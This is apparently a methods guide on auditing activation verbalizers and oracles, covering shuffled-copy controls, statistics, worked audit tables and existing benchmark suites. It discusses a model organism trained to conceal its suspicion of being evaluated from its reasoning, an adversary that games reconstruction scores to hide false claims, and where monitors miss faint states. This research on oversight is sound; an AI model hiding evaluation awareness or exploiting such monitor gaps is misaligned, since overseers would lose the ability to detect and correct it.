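A new probe that read the activation directly was better than the verbalizer at identifying the chosen words. It ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaced a true word with whichever false one gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still ranked the true word above the false one 95% of the time with RECAP, but fell to chance without it.

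An auditor can't apply RECAP to a finished model without training the model further, and RECAP covers only facts that someone chose in advance. Changing the chosen content inside the model barely affected its behavior, so the activation can store a fact that the model doesn't use. For any NLA, when a claim matters, a probe trained on the relevant property is a better check than the reconstruction score.

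### One explanation, claim by claim

Zhang and Turner published an explanation that shows how these checks work together. The source text recommends "Manual Resistance" exercises after using a training machine. Its example is a set on a squat machine followed by an exercise for the outer thigh, and it breaks off at "with a manual exer". Their standard NLA explained the activation at that last token. Its main claims can be checked as follows:

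| Claim in the explanation | Comparison with the source text |
|---|---|
| The text is about resistance training with equipment | Supported |
| It is marketing | Unclear, since it names a branded machine but also reads as advice |
| It is for elderly or disabled people | Unsupported |
| It involves a seated posture | Unsupported |
| It is for home fitness | Unsupported |
| It has a sentence beginning "To achieve adequate muscle output" | False |
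| It combines lower-body and upper-body exercise | False, since both exercises train the legs |
| It describes a combined routine | Supported |
| It ends partway through a word, at "exer" | Supported |
| The word will continue as "exercise" | A prediction that the source text can't settle |

Of the nine claims about the text, three are supported, five are unsupported or false, and one is unclear. The tenth is easy to check against the target model's next-token probabilities, which show whether it predicted "exercise".

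Deleting claims from this explanation could mislead an auditor because the fragment "exer" appears both in the invented sentence and in the correct description of the ending. Deleting either one leaves "exer" in the other, so each might seem unimportant. Deleting both would probably increase the error much more, since the reconstructor depends heavily on the end of the text. If deleting the invented sentence alone increased the error, the auditor could keep "exer" and change the rest of the sentence to find out which words had helped. For the false claim about upper-body exercise, changing "upper" to "lower" is more informative than deletion. A smaller error would suggest that the activation fits the true version better.

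The claim about elderly people needs to be compared with the NLA's explanations of other texts. If the NLA often mentions the elderly when it explains texts about exercise, the detail probably comes from its prior. If it does so only here, the target model may have associated this text with rehabilitation. The claim would then be wrong about the text but still reflect something in the activation.

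Given the same activation, the NLA that started from false summaries wrongly described the text as being about a book, but it also mentioned rehabilitation, home equipment and combining upper-body with lower-body exercise. The two NLAs learned from very different summaries and still produced several of the same unsupported details, so these were probably not random. The activation may represent the passage so vaguely that such details fit it, or the two verbalizers, both copies of Qwen, may fill the same gaps with the same guesses. Their agreement is consistent with both explanations, but activations from other exercise texts could distinguish them, because guesses from the prior would appear there as well.

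## Running a complete audit: a worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to use an Activation Oracle to find conversations in which a target model suspects it is being tested, and to explain what made it suspicious. Before running anything, the auditor should write down the question, the layer and positions of the activations, and the results that would count as failure. The conclusions will apply only to this use, because an oracle that identifies the topic of a conversation well may be useless for detecting suspicion.

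The auditor also needs conversations with known answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a model that labels its own conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning while still printing the sign in its answers. When the system prompt denied that the conversation was an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of responses on every dataset they tried. When the system prompt said it was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94% of responses to one set of harmful requests, up from 5%.

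These labels are limited because the sign mostly follows exam-like formats, such as multiple choice. It does not follow the other clue the original Qwen often mentioned, that a request seemed designed to probe its safety. An audit based on the sign therefore provides little evidence about that second kind of suspicion.

### Testing the tests

Each test needs a verbalizer that should fail it and a planted state that it should detect.

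The auditor makes a verbalizer that should fail by training a copy on shuffled pairs, giving each activation the answer that belongs to another activation with the same question. The copy learns the format and the usual answers, but not which answer fits which activation. On new activations, it should score near zero on every test of dependence. Its accuracy shows how well a verbalizer can score using the prior alone. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an oracle that scored 84% to 92.5% on three yes/no tasks it had not seen in training, and a shuffled copy should score about 50% on them. The extra training can be short, since *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that most of the improvement on its tests came in the first tenth of training.

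This control has a precedent in research on probes. A probe may predict parts of speech accurately because the activations contain them or because the probe has learned the task itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes to predict random labels, with each distinct word keeping the same label in every sentence. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than larger probes with similar accuracy.

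Giving each word a fixed random label is a poor control for a verbalizer. An activation usually identifies its word, and a verbalizer is a whole language model, so it can memorize the label that goes with each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, and the probe got 74.5% of the random labels right, only about 20 points less than on the real task. The auditor should therefore shuffle individual examples and use each one only once in training.

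The choice of which examples to shuffle together also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought would succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. The paper's controls therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, and the real probes still beat them by an average of 26 to 28 AUC points. For suspicion, the benchmark largely predicts the answer. The model that prints section signs did so on 99.7% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A second copy of the oracle, trained on answers shuffled within each benchmark, would show how well an oracle can do by recognizing the benchmark.

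Attribution scores need a similar check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) studied maps that highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier. It replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second check, which compares the maps with those of a classifier trained on shuffled labels, and notes that some well-regarded methods gave maps that did not depend on the model. If the activation's share of the attribution is as high in the shuffled copy as in the real verbalizer, the share shows only that something fills the activation's slot.

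The results of these checks can depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had looked insensitive to the model, passed when tested on images built so that the object determining the label was known. The auditor should therefore run the controls on the same kinds of conversation as the audit.

To plant the state, Denamganaï recommends steering the target model on an unchanged transcript and confirming the state by another method, such as judging how the steered model continues the conversation. The auditor should plant suspicion at several strengths, including faint ones.

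If a language model judges the explanations, it needs testing too. Denamganaï added the sentence "It mentions zorblax" to the true account in each set, and a remark that the word was central to the evidence. His judge then ranked the true account above the false ones 97.6% of the time when the evidence was an explanation, which showed that it was using the evidence. But when he gave two true accounts to the smaller model he used as a filter, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time, so he kept a false account only if that model rejected it in both orders.

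### Order, access and cost

The table assumes 240 labeled conversations and a separate set of 60 transcripts for the planted states. The auditor must be able to choose which activation goes into the slot.

| Step | Further access | Rough number of runs | Result that ends the audit early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted suspicion | Target model's internals | 60 transcripts, unsteered and at three strengths: 240 | The oracle misses even the strongest, so a negative result would mean nothing |
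| 2. Shuffled copies | Training code and data | One or two short training runs | None, but the auditor drops any test that a copy passes |
| 3. Empty slot and text-only reader | Text only | 480 | The oracle is as accurate with an empty slot |
| 4. Swapped activations | Text only | 5 per conversation: 1,200 | Explanations differ no more between conversations than within them, and step 5 is impossible |
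| 5. Log-probability gap | Token probabilities | 240 × 240 = 57,600 scoring passes | The gap is too small for the intended use |
| 6. Checks of claims and verdicts | Text only | None, since step 4 supplies the explanations | Claims are no more accurate than claims taken from other conversations |
| 7. Damage curves | Ability to alter activations | 125 for each of 20 activations: 2,500 | None |
| 8. Attribution | Weights and gradients | One or more passes for each of a few dozen words | None |

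Each scoring pass in step 5 takes much less time than writing an explanation. Steps 7 and 8 help explain earlier results and are worth running only if the verbalizer has passed the others. An outside auditor without training access can ask the developer for a shuffled copy. If the copy will take weeks, it makes sense to run step 3 first, because it may end the audit in an afternoon.

Torrielli and colleagues expect auditors to receive a fine-tuned copy of the model that the verbalizer was trained to read more often than that model itself, and say that training a new verbalizer for each copy would take more resources than the audit. An auditor who has a fine-tuned copy should plant the suspicion in that copy. The developer may also have trained the verbalizer to pass one of the tests, which would make a good result on that test weaker evidence. For example, *Building Better Activation Oracles*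 describes an attempt to reward an oracle for several qualities, including passing a swap test.

### Statistics

Any two systems being compared should answer questions about the same conversations. Li and colleagues compared verbalizers with a text-only baseline using McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one system gets right. Suppose that both systems answer correctly for 100 of 240 conversations and incorrectly for 60, while only the oracle is correct for 45 and only the text-only reader is correct for 35. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about three times in ten.

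The independent unit is the conversation rather than the token, because explanations from the same conversation resemble each other. Fifty explanations from each of 240 conversations make 12,000. If the correlation between explanations within a conversation is 0.3, these are equivalent to only 12,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 760, independent explanations. A confidence interval that treated all 12,000 as independent would be about four times too narrow.

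A bootstrap over conversations avoids this. The auditor draws 240 conversations at random with replacement, keeps all the explanations of each, recomputes the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Denamganaï used this method in his main experiment. In a second experiment, he resampled 388 individual items that came from only 77 questions, and he warns that those intervals are somewhat narrow.

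If an audit asks 20 independent questions and tests each at a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive by chance is 64%. Li and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 questions would be tested at a 0.25% threshold.

Choosing the best of several ways to read an answer has the same effect. In the study of the section-sign model, researchers tried 18 ways of reading an oracle's verdict, and the best had a median AUC of 63.2 over four benchmarks, where guessing gives 50. The same reading scored 36.2 when they switched off the oracle's training. The untrained version's own best reading scored 58.0, so the oracle's advantage was much smaller than it first appeared. It may be smaller still, because an AUC below 50 is also informative. Reversing the untrained version's ranking would turn 36.2 into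 63.8, slightly better than the oracle. An auditor should give the baseline the same choices, including the direction of the ranking, and make those choices on separate data.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the base rate of what it detects. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the conversations in which the model suspects a test and 10% of the others. In a balanced test set, 89% of its flags would be correct. The section-sign model printed its sign in 14.8% of ordinary chats and in 0.2% of a set of scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. At those base rates, 58% of the same detector's flags would be correct in the chats and 1.6% in the scenarios.

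### One audit from start to finish

All numbers in this example are invented. The target model prints a sign when it suspects a test. There are 240 conversations, thirty on each of eight subjects, and the sign appears in half of the conversations on each subject. The oracle receives the activations from just before the target model's reply, and the auditor asks it whether the target model suspects a test and why. A typical answer is "Yes, because the chemistry question asks for a single letter." The auditor can separately check the answer's subject (chemistry), verdict (yes) and reason (the request for a single letter).

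The audit starts with the planted states. With strong steering, the oracle ranks the steered version above the unsteered one for 57 of the 60 transcripts. At the weakest strength that still changes the model's behavior, it does so for only 34, and guessing would give about 30. The oracle can therefore report strong suspicion but misses it when it is faint.

The remaining results seem to conflict. The brackets show 95% intervals from resampling conversations.

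| Measure | Oracle | Shuffled copy | Text-only reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap against an empty slot | 9.6 nats | 8.8 nats | – |
| Gap against all 240 activations | 1.5 nats | 0.0 nats | – |
| Gap against the 30 on the same subject | 0.1 nats (0.0–0.2) | 0.0 nats | – |
| Correct subject | 84% | 13% | 98% |
| Correct reason | 11% | 9% | 72% |
| AUC of the verdict within each subject | 55 (48–62) | 50 (43–57) | 63 (56–70) |

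The gap against an empty slot is by far the largest, but the shuffled copy has nearly the same gap. This gap mainly reflects how oddly both verbalizers behave when the slot is empty, so the auditor discards it. The gap against the other activations is much smaller but real, since the shuffled copy's gap there is zero.

The small gap is consistent with the high accuracy on subjects. Always identifying the right one of eight equally common subjects takes log 8, or 2.1 nats, and being right 84% of the time takes at least 1.3. The oracle's answers carry 1.5 nats in total, but only 0.1 when all the activations come from conversations on one subject. So 1.4 nats concern the subject, and only 0.1 concern other details of the conversation.

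This also means that the oracle's answers can't contain a reliable verdict on suspicion. Within each subject, half of the conversations have the sign, so a perfect verdict would carry log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. The answers carry at most about 0.2 nats of any kind within a subject, so the auditor could have stopped at step 5. The labels support the same conclusion, since the interval for the verdict's AUC includes 50. The text-only reader scores 8 points higher, but the paired interval for that difference runs from −1 to 17, so the auditor can't conclude that it is better.

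The oracle's reasons are correct 11% of the time. When the auditor checks each conversation against a reason the oracle gave for another conversation on the same subject, 10% are correct. Reasons such as "the question asks for a single letter" are sometimes correct because they apply to many conversations.

The auditor skips steps 7 and 8 and could report:

The oracle usually identified the subject of a conversation from activations just before the reply. The reasons it gave for suspicion were about as accurate as reasons taken from other conversations on the same subject. It detected strong planted suspicion but missed faint suspicion. Its verdicts were not reliably better than guessing, so they are not evidence about individual conversations.

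These results don't show that the target model rarely suspects it is being tested, or that its activations contain no sign of suspicion. A probe could detect signs that the oracle missed, and the oracle might do better with activations from another layer or from later in the reply. It would also be wrong to report that the oracle's answers don't depend on its input.

Other patterns of results permit other conclusions:

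| Pattern of results | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, equally correct with an empty slot | The answers are no evidence about the target model |
| Large gap against an empty slot, none against swapped activations | The verbalizer reacts to having an activation but conveys nothing about which one |
| Gap across subjects, almost none within a subject | The verbalizer reads the subject, and its details deserve no weight |
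| Gap within a subject, but mostly false details | The activation influences the details, but their wording is unreliable |
| Correct details, but a text-only reader does as well | The verbalizer may only be recovering the text, which is useful when the transcript is missing |
| Detects planted states on identical text, but no labeled natural cases exist | It can detect this state at the tested strengths, and natural detections are leads to check by other means |
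| Also beats the strongest text-only reader on labeled natural cases | Its verdicts are evidence, if the report gives the hit rate, false-alarm rate and expected base rate |

### What existing evaluation suites cover

Three suites already test parts of this, though none has labels for whether a model suspects it is being tested. AObench, released with *Building Better Activation Oracles*, has eleven tasks. One takes activations from the same words preceded by different text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. In others, the oracle has to identify a secret word, a hidden number, the subject of a problem, or the answer a model would give if interrupted. The paper's training changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

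AObench has no established text-only baseline. The researchers once trained a model on the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed similarly to the oracles, but they were not certain enough of this result to call it strong evidence. Their language-model judges were also noisy on open-ended answers, so small differences in the average may mean little. The full paper reports a gain of about 0.05 from using five layers instead of one, while the conference abstract reports no substantial gain from multiple layers.

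*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) built a counterfactual benchmark by collecting surprising behavior from models and testing its causes with prompt edits. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict from the transcript whether such edits would change the behavior, with or without help from an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

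None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUC by −1.2 to +0.4 points, depending on the tool and settings, and every interval included zero. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but the NLA's explanations almost never stated that one caused the other. Building a set like this costs about $3,300 in model fees.

This benchmark scores the tool together with the agent that uses it, so it can't show whether a verbalizer's output depends on its activation. It also covers only causes that can be isolated by editing the prompt. The researchers consider the result a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved as it did because it suspected a test without saying so.

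Denamganaï's suite treats oversight as a communication game in which a judge uses the verbalizer's text to pick a true account from a set with up to eight false ones. Editing can make the false accounts easy to spot, so the suite needs a shuffled-evidence control, which gives the judge explanations of unrelated conversations. With this control, the judge still ranked the true account above a false one 56% of the time for Qwen. For Gemma, an Activation Oracle's text closed 19% of the distance from the control's score to a perfect score, somewhat less than an NLA's text did.

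A second task is to judge whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, which Denamganaï determined by running the model again without the hint. A reader could do well by assuming that any hint toward a wrong answer was the cause, so he also scored the cases in which every hint was wrong. Linear probes on Qwen's activations detected the hint's influence with an AUC of 72 to 73. None of the 465 NLA explanations mentioned a hint.

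The suite uses one explanation of one activation per conversation. Its false accounts are edited versions of true ones, so it doesn't test whether a reader would notice details that the verbalizer invented. Its oracle received only the request "Describe this text" and read a layer it wasn't trained to read. Asking it specifically about suspicion, at a layer it was trained to read, could give a better result.
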